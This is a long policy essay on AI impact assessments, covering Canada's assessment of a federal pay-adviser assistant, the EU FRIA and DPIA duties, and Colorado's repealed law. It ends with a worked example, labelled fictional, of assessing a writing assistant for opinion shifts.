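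For the question on health and well-being, the department chose "Moderate impact" because the assistant would spare advisers dull work and make them happier. The assessment tool therefore added two points of risk for a benefit to staff. In its explanation, the department did not mention the employees whose pay is wrong.

The August form has a mitigation score of 38, of which 22 points come from the section on procedural fairness. That section covers audit trails, reasons, access controls and the adviser's power to overrule the system. The mitigation score qualified for the 15% deduction, which lowers the raw score from 54 to 45.9, and the tool reports a current score of 46. The April form, with a mitigation score of 37, got the same deduction and the same current score. The forms do not include the maximum scores, so they don't show how close the assistant came to Level III.

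The score put the assistant in Level II, which did not require a human to make the decision. The department kept advisers in charge anyway. It had already decided to do so by the time it published the first form, so the impact level can't be the reason.

### What changed between April and August

According to Public Services and Procurement Canada's *GC HR and Pay* (2024), its entry for the assessment on an open-data site, the first version marked the start of testing with synthetic data (made-up records that resemble real ones), and the second marked the start of testing with production data (real records from Phoenix). The raw score did not change between the two versions, although the move to real records was the most important change to the project for the people in them.

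The score did not change because the department had already answered many questions as if the assistant used real data. In its April form, the department said that the system used personal information classified as Protected B or C, but also that none of the data came from a live source. Answering for the planned system was cautious and probably sensible, but it meant that the score could not reflect the increase in risk when the assistant began using real data.

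The only scored answer that changed was on whether information would stay within a closed system, which the form defines as one with no connections to the internet, an intranet or any other system. The department answered "No" in April and "Yes" in August, which earned the extra mitigation point. But in August it still answered "Yes" on interfacing with other IT systems, and added that database queries would gather the data. Taken literally, these answers contradict each other. Perhaps staff copied records out of Phoenix and ran the assistant on them in isolation. That would be a real safeguard, and a new one, but the department did not describe it.

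In April the department justified its low rating for effects on equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy by saying that there were no such effects from "using AI and synthetic data". In August it changed only the word "synthetic", to "production". The original reason no longer applied, because real records, unlike made-up ones, can expose people's salaries. In both versions the department also admitted that it had not verified whether its use of personal information was consistent with its existing privacy assessments, which added one point to the risk score. It earned a mitigation point for having done a privacy impact assessment or intending to do one, and the form does not distinguish between the two.

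Other edits in August made the description more specific. The department added the AS-03 example and the database queries, and named collective agreements among the assistant's sources. It also mentioned automating the repetitive parts of advisers' case notes, which may mean the assistant had started to draft them. As safeguards, the department added that transactions would go through the checks already in place in the pay process, and that the assistant ignores details a case doesn't need, such as names and, for acting pay, dates of birth.

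Of the design changes, leaving out unnecessary details is the one the assessment is most likely to have caused. The form includes a question about what data the system collects, and a team that has to list the fields may notice that it doesn't need some of them. But a programmer may equally have left the details out because they don't affect the calculation. The department gives that reason and doesn't mention the assessment. The switch to real data had been a possibility since April, when the department wrote that the synthetic test might lead to "using real data". The consultations with advisers, which did shape the product, began about six months before the first form came out.

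Both versions report that the assistant had so far cut the time advisers spend on an acting case by an average of 22%. This claim should have changed in the later version. The figure was already in the April form, so it cannot come from the production-data tests that began in August. The department does not say how many cases it timed or how often the advice was right.

### What the form reveals about generated text, and what it misses

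The form does collect some useful facts about a product that writes text. In the open-ended answers, the department identified the documents the assistant relies on and explained that the assistant shows the steps behind each recommendation and that the adviser can check and amend its analysis. The department also committed to recording every recommendation, the version of the system that produced it, the official responsible, and each time an adviser overrode the system. These records would let an investigator reconstruct a bad decision months later.

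When asked on the form whether clients would have a process for challenging a decision, the department also answered "No". Employees may have other routes, such as a union grievance, but the department listed none. The directive requires a way to challenge decisions, so this answer should have stopped the project until one was in place. Instead, the assistant only missed a few points and still received the full deduction.

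The form's largest omission is invented or misread facts. Version 0.10.0 has questions about biased, outdated and unreliable data, which assume that errors come from the input. But a language model can misstate a collective agreement even when it is given the correct text. For example, an employee's record might show the right AS-03 salary, but the assistant reads the wrong row of the pay table and reports a discrepancy. An adviser who trusts that report will replace the correct salary with a wrong one. The existing checks might catch the mistake, but no question in the form required the department to measure how often the assistant makes such mistakes.

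The form treats the adviser as the protection against such errors but includes no question about how well that protection works. The department wrote that the assistant "eliminates the need to look up information manually", but looking up the rule is how an adviser would discover that the assistant had got it wrong. Checking every source would use up much of the time saved, but without checking, advisers are approving advice they have not verified. References to the source documents help because they make checking quicker. The list of steps helps less, since a language model can write a plausible account of its reasoning that does not match how it reached the answer.

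A log of overrides is not enough to measure over-reliance, because a low override rate could mean that the advice is good or that nobody is checking it. The department could tell these apart by planting known errors in test cases and counting how many the advisers caught, but the form has no question that would prompt such a test.

The form only partly covers changes to the underlying model. The department promised to log all changes to the model and the system and to record which version supported each decision, which helps trace an error after an update. But no question covers whether the department would retest the assistant if a supplier replaced the model, or whether the supplier would announce the change. An update could alter how the assistant reads pay tables even if the department changed none of its own code.

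Around the time of the first assessment, the Government of Canada's questionnaire had only 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions. It has since grown, and the 2026 version covers checks on accuracy, so a department assessing the same assistant today would at least have to consider them.

### From prototype to production

The department listed the project's phase as "Design" in both forms, but advisers were soon using the assistant for real work. Some months before the government chose Dayforce in May 2025, iNFOnews reported that 30 advisers had used it to process more than 4,300 backlog transactions during testing. The directive therefore seems to cover the pilot, which would make peer review mandatory at Level II. The department's published history of the assessment lists the April and August releases but no peer review.

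Public Services and Procurement Canada did keep another promise it made in the form, which was to carry out and publish a Gender-based Analysis Plus, the Canadian government's method for examining how a policy affects people of different genders and backgrounds. The promise earned two mitigation points, and the department has released a *GBA Plus Analysis Report* on the Virtual Assistant. It has not linked the analysis to any change in the assistant.

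The department also set up an ethics board for AI in human resources and pay. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *GC HR and Pay* (2025) describes a committee of executives from several federal organisations that meets quarterly and advises the people in charge of each product. The department's own chief data officer for human capital management chairs it. The board may well improve products by asking difficult questions early, but it is not an accountability forum because it cannot order changes.

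It is also unclear how much the assistant has helped with the backlog. The Hill Times reported a target of 160,000 cases in 15 months. The number of waiting transactions fell from 327,000 in April 2025 to 206,000 in March 2026, but the share that the Pay Centre processed through automation also fell, from about 28% to 24%. These figures do not show the assistant's effect separately, and cases that an adviser closes with its help may count as manual. The department also credits extra staff and bulk processing. The Government of Canada's *AI Strategy for the Federal Public Service 2025-2027* states that the assistant "minimizes errors", but neither form contains any measurements to support this claim.

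In March 2026, Public Services and Procurement Canada published an assessment of the Compensation Virtual Assistant, which was about to enter production. The department's *GC HR and Pay* (2026) describes the assistant as a search tool that checks advisers' questions against approved policies and generates structured summaries with links to the original documents. The description again does not name a model or mention peer review.

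This sounds like a narrower product than the prototype, which took in employees' records and recommended what to do with each case. If the new assistant only searches policies, that would be the project's most valuable design change, because the tool would need far less personal information and an adviser could check its summaries by following a link. The department does not say whether the new tool replaces the earlier one or why its description differs. A privacy concern raised during the assessment could explain the narrower scope, but so could poor results in the pilot or the advisers' original complaint about looking things up. A published peer review, with the department's response, might have explained the difference.

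## Legal duties in the European Union and Colorado

Unlike Canada's directive, which binds only federal departments, European Union law also binds companies, and it requires two kinds of impact assessment. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required data protection impact assessments since 2018. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), which certain organisations must complete before they use a high-risk AI system. EU lawmakers have postponed the FRIA requirement to December 2027, so there is no evidence yet on whether it changes products. The US state of Colorado enacted an impact assessment requirement in 2024 and repealed it in 2026, before it applied to anyone.

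### Which organisations must complete a FRIA

The AI Act requires a FRIA only from certain deployers, and only if the system falls under Annex III. This annex lists high-risk uses, including sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets public benefits. Deployers are organisations that use the system in their own work. Developers, which the Act calls "providers", have other duties.

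The duty, set out on the European Commission's *Article 27* page, covers public bodies and private organisations that provide public services. They need a FRIA for every use in Annex III except critical infrastructure, such as power supply. The European Commission's *Recital 96*, from the Act's preamble, mentions education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as areas where private organisations may provide public services. Any organisation also needs a FRIA if it uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life or health insurance. A private bank that scores loan applicants therefore needs one, but a supermarket chain that ranks job applicants does not, although its system is also high-risk.

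The deployer must describe:

- the work process in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the kinds of people and groups the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to them, taking into account what the developer has disclosed
- how people will oversee the system
- what it will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain.

The last item is a plan for responding after harm occurs. Like American environmental law, Article 27 imposes a procedural duty. It does not require the deployer to reduce a risk before launch, compare the system with another way of doing the work, or give up a system that is too risky. A council could predict in its FRIA that an assistant will treat some claimants unfairly and still comply with Article 27, though equality law or the GDPR might then stop the council from using it.

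After completing the FRIA, the deployer must send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the AI Act, but does not have to wait for approval. The regulator has other powers to demand changes to a dangerous system, so it could act as an accountability forum, but Article 27 does not require it to read the results. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as an equality commission, can obtain documents through the regulator. Public bodies must also enter a summary of the FRIA's findings in an EU database, most of which is public. The Act sets EU-wide maximum fines for breaches of a list of provisions, but Article 27 is not on the list, so each country has to decide the penalty for skipping a FRIA.

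The duty applies to the first use of a system, and the deployer must update the FRIA when anything the FRIA covers changes. The deployer may rely on an earlier FRIA from a similar case or on an assessment by the developer. This saves work, but two councils that buy the same assistant may differ in the things a FRIA is supposed to examine, such as how much time their officials have to check a draft.

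### The new start date

Article 27 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027, along with the other rules for high-risk uses in Annex III. Lawmakers said the main reasons were delays with technical standards and national regulators. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards, on quality management.

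The delay may last longer for systems already in use. If a system is on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules apply only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A bank could therefore install a credit-scoring assistant in November 2027 and postpone its FRIA until the developer redesigned the product. The amending law does not settle whether replacing the underlying language model counts as a significant change. It probably should count if the new model processes applications differently. Because suppliers replace models often, the answer will determine how long the exemption lasts in practice.

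Deployers also lack an official form. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, must produce a questionnaire for deployers, but the Commission was still collecting comments on a draft in November 2026 (European Commission, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*).

### The data protection duty already in force

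Article 35 of the GDPR makes controllers, the organisations that decide why and how to use personal data, responsible for completing DPIAs. It identifies new technology as a likely source of high risk and lists some cases that always require a DPIA. One is systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. Another is large-scale use of sensitive data, such as health records.

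In the DPIA the controller describes the data use and its purpose, judges whether it is necessary and proportionate, assesses the risks to people, and sets out measures to address those risks. It must ask its data protection officer for advice, if it has one, and where appropriate seek the views of the people concerned. If a high risk would remain despite the measures, the controller must consult the data protection authority before starting. The authority normally has eight weeks to reply in writing, and it can prohibit the data use. A DPIA therefore has more force than a FRIA, but because the authority can stop a project after a finding of high remaining risk, controllers also have a reason to conclude that the remaining risk is low.

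| | DPIA (GDPR, Article 35) | FRIA (AI Act, Article 27) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In force | Since May 2018 | From 2 December 2027 |
| Who must do it | Any controller, public or private | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of credit-scoring or life and health insurance systems |
| What triggers it | Use of personal data likely to cause high risk | First use of a high-risk system under Annex III |
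| Measures before launch | Required | Not explicitly required, apart from human oversight |
| Who sees it | The authority, if it asks or if high risk remains | The market surveillance authority, in every case |

Dewitte's *The Many Shades of Impact Assessments* reviews 177 decisions on Article 25 of the GDPR, involving 26 data protection authorities in 24 countries, up to the end of 2023. Article 25 requires controllers to build data protection into the design of their systems, and Dewitte reads it together with Article 35. In the largest category of decisions, the authorities criticised a missing or inadequate risk assessment. For example, the Irish authority found that Facebook's Irish company had not properly considered the risks to children when it made their contact details public on Instagram business accounts. The Polish authority reprimanded a waste company for failing to consider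 human error in its risk assessment, after the company printed a list of addresses where people were in quarantine with COVID-19.

Authorities required measures ranging from small adjustments to a complete overhaul of how an organisation used data. European regulators can make an organisation change a product when its assessment is poor. In these cases, though, the pressure came from the regulator, often after the harm had occurred. The decisions do not show how often a DPIA prevents a problem, because authorities have no case to decide when a controller fixes a fault early.

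### Combining the two assessments

A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) covers people's rights and freedoms in general, so it overlaps with a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). If a council uses an AI assistant to write to benefit claimants, both should cover the risks of discrimination and of exposing health records. The FRIA is more likely to include the risk that a vague refusal letter leaves a claimant unable to challenge the decision, because it starts with the effect on the person rather than the use of data.

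The original AI Act made the FRIA a complement to the DPIA. The 2026 amendment states more directly that a deployer may refer to sections of its DPIA in the FRIA, or copy relevant parts into it. Many organisations will probably write one document for both. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a 64-page combined form in Catalan, includes separate checks for whether each assessment is necessary. It then covers data protection topics such as data minimisation, accuracy and the lawfulness of using data to train AI.

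To make FRIAs easier, the Catalan Data Protection Authority published free software for completing them on 7 October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*). The user describes the system and selects the rights it may affect. For each right, the user rates how probable the harm is, how many people are exposed to it, how serious it would be and how hard it would be to undo. The user then enters mitigation measures, and the program recalculates the remaining risk and exports a report.

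The software follows a method that the authority presented in January 2025, after a working group led by the law professor Alessandro Mantelero had applied it to four real cases. The method rates each right separately, whereas points in Canada's questionnaire are interchangeable. The organisation supplies every rating itself, including the lower ones after mitigation. A council that writes "officials will check every letter" and lowers its risk rating will get a better result even if the officials lack the time to do so. The authority warns that the results depend on what the organisation enters.

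Other guides also try to make the assessment more useful. ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights' *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* divides the work into five phases and is written mainly for public authorities. The Dutch government has had its own fundamental rights assessment for some years. In *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, Mantelero (2026) offers a version for researchers applying for EU funding and considers how to combine it with the ethics review they already undergo.

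### A different assessment for the most capable models

Since August 2025 the AI Act has also imposed duties on companies that make general-purpose models, the language models and similar systems that other products build on. They must document their models, with some exceptions for open-source releases. Companies with the most capable models must also test them and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm, such as a model helping someone make weapons.

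The developer carries out that assessment before anyone knows how a particular customer will use the model. Even convincing evidence that the model won't help anyone build a weapon doesn't show whether a council's refusal letters misstate housing law. Neither the council nor an employer can use the assessment in place of a DPIA or FRIA, though the developer's documentation may help them complete one.

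### One writing assistant in three uses

Suppose a company sells a writing assistant that drafts, summarises and rewrites text. One customer uses it for private email, another to screen job applicants and a third to draft decisions on council benefits.

| Use | High-risk under the AI Act? | FRIA | DPIA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private email | Not as a use | Nobody | Not the user; probably the developer |
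| A company screens job applicants | Yes | Nobody, unless the company provides public services | The employer, almost certainly |
| A council drafts benefit decisions | Yes, if the assistant evaluates the claim | The council, from December 2027 | The council, almost certainly |

Someone who uses generative AI to write a private email to a friend has no duty to carry out an impact assessment. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes "personal non-professional activity", as quoted in Springlex's *Article 27 Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, and the GDPR has a similar exception for household use. These exceptions cover the user but not the developer, which may store the emails or train its model on them. The developer probably needs a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), because the emails contain private information about other people as well as the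 user, and there may be millions of them. The DPIA is also the assessment most likely to improve the product, because the developer controls how long the emails are stored and whether they are used for training by default.

**Job applicants.** The European Commission's *Employment* page, which gives examples for applying the Act, treats a system as high-risk if it ranks applicants, puts them into categories such as "high fit", or scores their written answers. An assistant ranks applicants when a recruiter pastes in twenty CVs and asks for the best five. The recruiter's final say makes no difference, because a tool can be high-risk if it materially influences the decision (Angene, 2026, *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*).

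An ordinary private employer does not need an FRIA, because it isn't a public body and hiring is not one of the uses for which every deployer must do one. A public hospital that used the assistant to screen nurses would need one. Both need a DPIA, which could lead to practical changes, such as removing names and photographs before the assistant processes a CV. Some recruitment uses are not high-risk: the Commission exempts automatic emails that acknowledge applications, and it places tools that help candidates improve their own CVs outside the category. If an applicant and an employer used the same assistant on the same CV, the high-risk rules would cover only the employer's use.

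**Benefit decisions.** Whether the council's assistant is high-risk depends on how much it contributes to the decision. According to the European Commission's *Essential Services* page, a system that recommends whether to grant a benefit is high-risk, as is a chatbot that answers an official's legal questions about a particular claim. The Commission exempts tools that translate applications, answer factual questions such as the claimant's age, or summarise medical reports, provided the official reviews the relevant information.

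None of these examples is exactly a drafting tool. An assistant that improves the wording of a decision the official has already made, using reasons the official supplies, resembles a translation tool, and the council probably needs no FRIA. If the assistant reads the file and drafts a refusal with reasons, it has in effect recommended an outcome, so the council should treat it as high-risk and complete a FRIA. In either case, the council needs a DPIA if the files contain health or family information about many claimants.

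The exemption for summaries contrasts with Canada's rules, which cover a summary that officers use to decide whether someone qualifies. The European position depends on the official checking the original reports. That check takes up some of the time the summary was meant to save, and a busy official may skip it, as an adviser in Canada's pay offices might. The Slovenian regulator AKOS notes that an Annex III system that profiles individuals is always high-risk, so an assistant that used a claimant's file to predict fraud could not be exempt. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) wants authorities to apply all such exemptions narrowly and to monitor how developers use them.

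### When the assistant has no fixed purpose

These answers depend on somebody having decided what the assistant is for. Under the AI Act, an assistant's intended purpose is the use that the developer states in its instructions, advertising and technical documents.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would classify a general-purpose system as high-risk if its developer presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. The Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's purpose. A sentence excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows recruiters using the product. The draft dates from May 2026, and even the final version will not bind courts.

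On a literal reading, a council that bought such an assistant only to polish speeches could still be deploying a high-risk system and have to complete a FRIA under Article 27. The same kind of use would need no assessment in Canada. Assessing the speech work would waste effort, but the council would have to record how staff plan to use the assistant, and might discover that the benefits office plans to use it for other purposes.

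If the developer does exclude benefit decisions clearly and everywhere, a council that uses the assistant for them anyway may have changed the product's purpose. Under the draft guidelines, a deployer who does this can take on the developer's duties, including technical documentation and testing. The AI Act requires the original developer to share documents and technical access with whoever takes over its role, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn the product into a high-risk system. The council would then be responsible for a model it didn't build and might be unable to examine. For most councils, that ought to be a good reason to choose another product or not use the assistant for claims.

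### What Colorado enacted in 2024

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205 would have applied to some deployers that Article 27 leaves out. It covered deployers doing business in the state that used AI to make, or as a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about education, jobs, lending, essential government services, healthcare, housing, insurance or legal services. The supermarket chain that needs no FRIA in Europe would have had to assess its hiring software in Colorado.

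A deployer would have completed an impact assessment at least once a year, and again within 90 days of a substantial modification to the system. The assessment had to include:

- the system's purpose, intended uses and benefits
- any known or foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination, and the steps taken to reduce it
- the kinds of data that went in and the outputs that came out
- any data the deployer had used to customise the system
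- measures of performance and known limitations
- what the deployer told consumers, and how it monitored the system after launch.

After a modification, the deployer also had to state how closely its use of the system had matched the developer's intended uses. This disclosure would have been useful for a writing assistant, whose uses change even when the software doesn't. Deployers had to keep the assessments for at least three years after they stopped using the system. The state attorney general could demand them, but the public could not. Businesses with fewer than 50 employees were exempt if they met certain conditions, such as not training the system on their own data.

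The assessment supported deployers' substantive duty to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. A deployer that had complied with the rules, including the assessment, would start any case with a legal presumption that it had taken reasonable care. This gave businesses a strong reason to complete the assessment, though not necessarily to do it well. The law was narrower than the FRIA in another way, because the duty covered only discrimination. An assistant that misread every applicant's CV equally often would have harmed people without discriminating against any group.

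The law did not treat a technology as high-risk if it communicated with consumers in natural language to give information, recommendations or answers, and was subject to an acceptable-use policy that prohibited discriminatory or harmful content. It also exempted spell-checkers. Neither exemption applied once the product made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one. For example, an assistant used for everyday email would not have been high-risk, but it could have become so if a recruiter asked it to rank applicants, and the employer would have needed to notice that change in use.

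### Delay and repeal

Industry opposed the 2024 law, and Governor Jared Polis had reservations about it. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) describes what followed. Legislators could not agree on a revision in 2025 and moved the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the law in federal court. The Department of Justice intervened, and a court issued an injunction. On 14 May 2026, about six weeks before the law was due to take effect, Senate Bill 26-189 repealed it and replaced it with one that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

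The repeal ended the duty to complete annual impact assessments, and the new law does not appear to replace it. The law seems to rely on telling people about automated decisions, explaining unfavourable ones, and letting people correct their data and ask for human review. These rights could help an applicant whom the software has already rejected, but they do not require the employer to consider the risk before using the software, and they leave the attorney general no assessments to compare.

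The 2024 duty never applied, so it provides no evidence about whether assessments work. Some companies may have prepared for it and changed their products, but they did not have to publish what they had done.

Colorado's Privacy Act, an older law, still requires a business to do a data protection assessment before it uses personal data in ways that create a heightened risk of harm, including some kinds of profiling and any use of sensitive data. The attorney general can ask for the assessment. The requirement would help little with hiring, because the Act doesn't protect people as job applicants.

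California comes closer to covering the hiring assistant. Its privacy regulations, in effect since January 2026, require larger businesses to complete a risk assessment before certain uses of personal information and to submit information about their assessments to the state's privacy agency. Businesses have until the end of 2027 to assess uses that began before the regulations took effect. They must assess automated technology used for significant decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education or healthcare if it replaces or substantially replaces human judgment. An employer that simply accepted the assistant's ranking would therefore need an assessment, but one whose recruiters properly examine each application might not need one on this ground. The developer of the email assistant might need an assessment for a different reason, such as handling sensitive information. The council would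 not need one because the regulations cover businesses, not public bodies.

### The arguments for and against a legal duty

Supporters of mandatory assessments want organisations to explain their decisions. *Impact Assessments for Artificial Intelligence*, from the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, argues that an assessment makes an organisation "show its work" by documenting, for instance, why it chose one set of training data over the alternatives. A legal duty also lets a regulator demand the document and compare it with others that follow the same form. If fifty councils submitted FRIAs for the same assistant and only three had tested its letters for invented facts, the regulator could ask the other 47 why they had not.

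That benefit depends on the form. Article 27 does not require test results, so readers could compare fifty FRIAs easily and still learn very little. On the form for Canada's pay assistant, for example, the department could report that a payroll system had little effect on people's finances. FRA has asked for clear and consistent guidance on FRIAs, and the AI Office's final questionnaire will matter more than the wording of Article 27.

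The most common objection is cost. In the 2026 amendment, EU lawmakers admitted to "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected", but they were referring to all the rules for high-risk systems, including technical standards and product checks, so this is little evidence about the cost of a FRIA. The Bipartisan Policy Center also calls assessments costly and time-consuming, but proposes lighter reviews for less sensitive products instead of abandoning them. Letting deployers reuse their DPIAs should also reduce the cost, since a council that has already described its data, claimants and safeguards has done much of the work for a FRIA.

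Another objection is that organisations will fill in forms and change nothing. The Bipartisan Policy Center worries that an assessment may be "applied rigorously by an ethics board but ignored by the business unit". ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights wrote their guide partly to prevent this, and CADE's *ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights publish guide* describes the guide's aim as meaningful governance rather than "formal compliance exercises". But a guide cannot make a reluctant organisation act. The decisions Dewitte reviewed are a better reply, because in them regulators treated poor assessments as a fault and ordered changes. Doing the same for the FRIA will require national authorities with the staff to read the forms and check whether deployers kept their promises, and some countries were late even in setting up those authorities.

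The strongest objection to applying the rules to writing assistants is that the rules suit systems with a single purpose. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm that advises businesses, argues that the Commission's draft guidelines presume broadly marketed systems to be high-risk, and that the conditions for avoiding this presumption "may set a high bar". Many developers advertise the same assistant for human resources, legal research and public-sector work.

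The Commission's approach is reasonable where a developer profits from advertising its assistant to recruiters, since the developer can hardly claim that screening applicants was never the purpose. It is harder to defend for a plain drafting tool whose developer forgot to exclude a use in one brochure. The rule could still lead a developer to remove a CV-ranking feature, or block benefit files, to stay out of the high-risk category. The legal classification would be the cause of such a change, possibly before anyone had completed an assessment.

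## A writing assistant assessed step by step

In this invented example, a company with 10 million users plans to add a writing assistant to its email and document software. As a user types, the assistant suggests the next few words or the rest of the sentence in grey, and the user presses a key to accept the suggestion. A rewrite button returns a new version of any text the user selects. The company pays a supplier for access to a language model instead of training its own. It sends the supplier the text around the cursor and displays the reply.

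The company, its test results and its decisions are fictional. They illustrate how an assessment could change a product, but they are not evidence that any assessment has done so. The published studies that the company's assessment team relies on are real.

### Purpose, people and uses

The team first defines the assistant's purpose as saving users time on routine messages without changing what they mean. The team can test both parts of this definition. "Helping people write" would be too vague, because no test result could contradict it.

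The time saved may be less than the company hopes. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, studied 1,291 sessions in which people wrote a short post with inline suggestions. On average these writers took about 31% of their text from the model but finished only about 7.5% sooner than people writing alone, probably because they spent so much time reading suggestions. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, measured time savings of 30% to 35% with a system that showed suggestions much sooner after the writer paused. Because these estimates differ so much, the company has to time its own users.

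The assistant also affects people who never use it, such as recipients, who judge a sender by the text. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) gave 802 readers 20p each and let them entrust some of it to the writer of a political paragraph. Readers entrusted about 1.6p more to writers who had used AI.

Other people are affected because the text is about them or their work. A manager who presses the rewrite button on a performance review may affect the career of someone who has never seen the product. The University of Chicago's *Who Gets Hired, Paid and Liked* describes research on how AI writing tools could influence gender bias through such reviews and through hiring memos. In science, *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) looked at papers submitted to a large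 AI conference that had one human-written and one AI-written review. The AI-written reviews gave scores about a full point higher on average, although a detection tool, which can make mistakes, decided which reviews were AI-written. The higher scores helped the researchers who received them but put those whose reviewers wrote unaided at a disadvantage.

The team interviews pilot customers and reads old support requests to list foreseeable uses. It finds meeting requests, complaints, minutes, condolences, job references and legal letters. Misuse includes phishing emails and fake product reviews, but also ordinary users going beyond the tool's intended purpose. For example, a recruiter might use the rewrite button to turn job applications into one-line verdicts, which could make the product high-risk under European law.

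### Why rare faults matter at this scale

If each of the 10 million users sees 20 suggestions a day, the assistant produces 200 million a day. If one in a thousand is faulty, users see 200,000 faulty suggestions a day. Each user would see one about every 50 days, too rarely for most people to notice a pattern or complain.

Users would ignore most of these faulty suggestions. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, people accepted 1,476 of the 12,015 suggestions they saw, or 12.3%. At that rate, about 25,000 faults a day would end up in users' text. The figure could be lower if users spot the faults. But some faults do harm even if the user rejects the suggestion, for example by displaying somebody else's salary.

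Scale also determines how large a test must be. If one suggestion in 1,000 is faulty, a team that checks 300 has a 74% chance of finding no faults. If it checks 3,000 at random and finds none, it can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit on the rate is roughly three divided by the number of fault-free trials.

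The team sets a threshold for each harm before it sees any results, because a team facing a launch date can usually find a reason to accept whatever it measured. No law or study supplies these thresholds, so the team uses its own judgement and records its reasons.

### Shifts in users' opinions

Much of the concern about writing assistants influencing users' opinions goes back to an experiment with GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a post on whether social media is good for society. They randomly assigned people to write alone, with an assistant that argued for social media, or with one that argued against it. Another 500 people judged what opinions the posts expressed.

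People who wrote with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Few people noticed the slant, and even when the model contradicted their own views, only 30% considered its suggestions unbalanced.

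Jakesch and colleagues had instructed the model to take a side, so its influence may have been greater than an ordinary assistant's. Bhat and colleagues used the same kind of slanted assistant to study how the influence works, and interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions. Suggestions often arrived before the writers had worked out what they thought, so the writers began by asking themselves whether they agreed with the model. One said that a suggestion "kinda convinced me that the cons are more".

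In the larger set of sessions, writers who saw a suggestion on a topic had roughly four times the odds of mentioning that topic. That figure probably overstates the assistant's influence, because a model that continues a writer's sentence tends to suggest topics the writer has already begun to discuss. But writers randomly assigned the favourable assistant also covered different topics from those assigned the critical one, which suggests that the assistant had some influence.

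The best evidence on ordinary models comes from Röttger and colleagues. In their main experiment, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a version from each person's numerical rating, notes or full paragraph, and the person could edit it. More than 10,000 readers rated the paragraphs without knowing which were written with AI. Writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale and 7.8 points more confident when they used AI. Most writers said they would not want AI to make them seem more extreme, but they edited its text only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases.

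This experiment measured how opinions come across to readers, not whether the writers changed their minds. It also treated each writer's own paragraph as the standard, but about half of the writers who preferred the AI version said it expressed their opinion better. Some of the "distortion" may therefore be a correction of weak writing.

Abdulhai and colleagues found a seemingly opposite effect. They asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them access to a model. The share of essays that took no side was 69% higher among heavy users than among people without access. Participants chose how much to use the model, so the heavy users may have had weaker opinions to begin with. The models in the British experiment always received the writer's position, whereas someone who just asks for an essay may get a balanced one. An assistant could therefore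 make some users sound more extreme and others more neutral, and a test that averaged the two might show no shift.

For its own test, the team recruits 1,500 people and records their positions, on a scale from 0 to 100, on workplace questions such as whether staff should return to the office. Each person writes about one question, first alone and then with the assistant, and readers estimate the writer's position from each text. The assistant fails if the readers' estimates are, on average, more than two points further from the writers' real positions when the writers use it. A week later, the team asks the writers for their positions again and compares any change with the change in a group that wrote only without the assistant. The assistant also fails if the two changes differ by more than two points.

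If the assistant fails, warning users will probably not help. Röttger and colleagues warned people that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme, but this had no reliable effect on what they accepted. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's position reduced the effect from 7.4 points to 6.2, which could be chance. It fell to 3.4 points when the model wrote several versions and a trained scoring program picked the one it predicted would best match the writer's position. But people then preferred the AI's text to their own only 49% of the time, compared with 59% without the fix, probably because it also sounded less clear and confident. Few product managers would accept that loss voluntarily, which is another reason to set the threshold first.

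Changing the interface may cost less. Bhat and colleagues recommend showing inline suggestions only when the writer's direction is clear, putting new ideas in a sidebar, and offering more than one option. Shorter suggestions may also help. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a study of gender bias and single-word suggestions, cites earlier research in which longer suggestions influenced opinions more. The team's first alternative is therefore to limit inline suggestions to five words and offer new arguments only when the user asks for them.

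### A more uniform style

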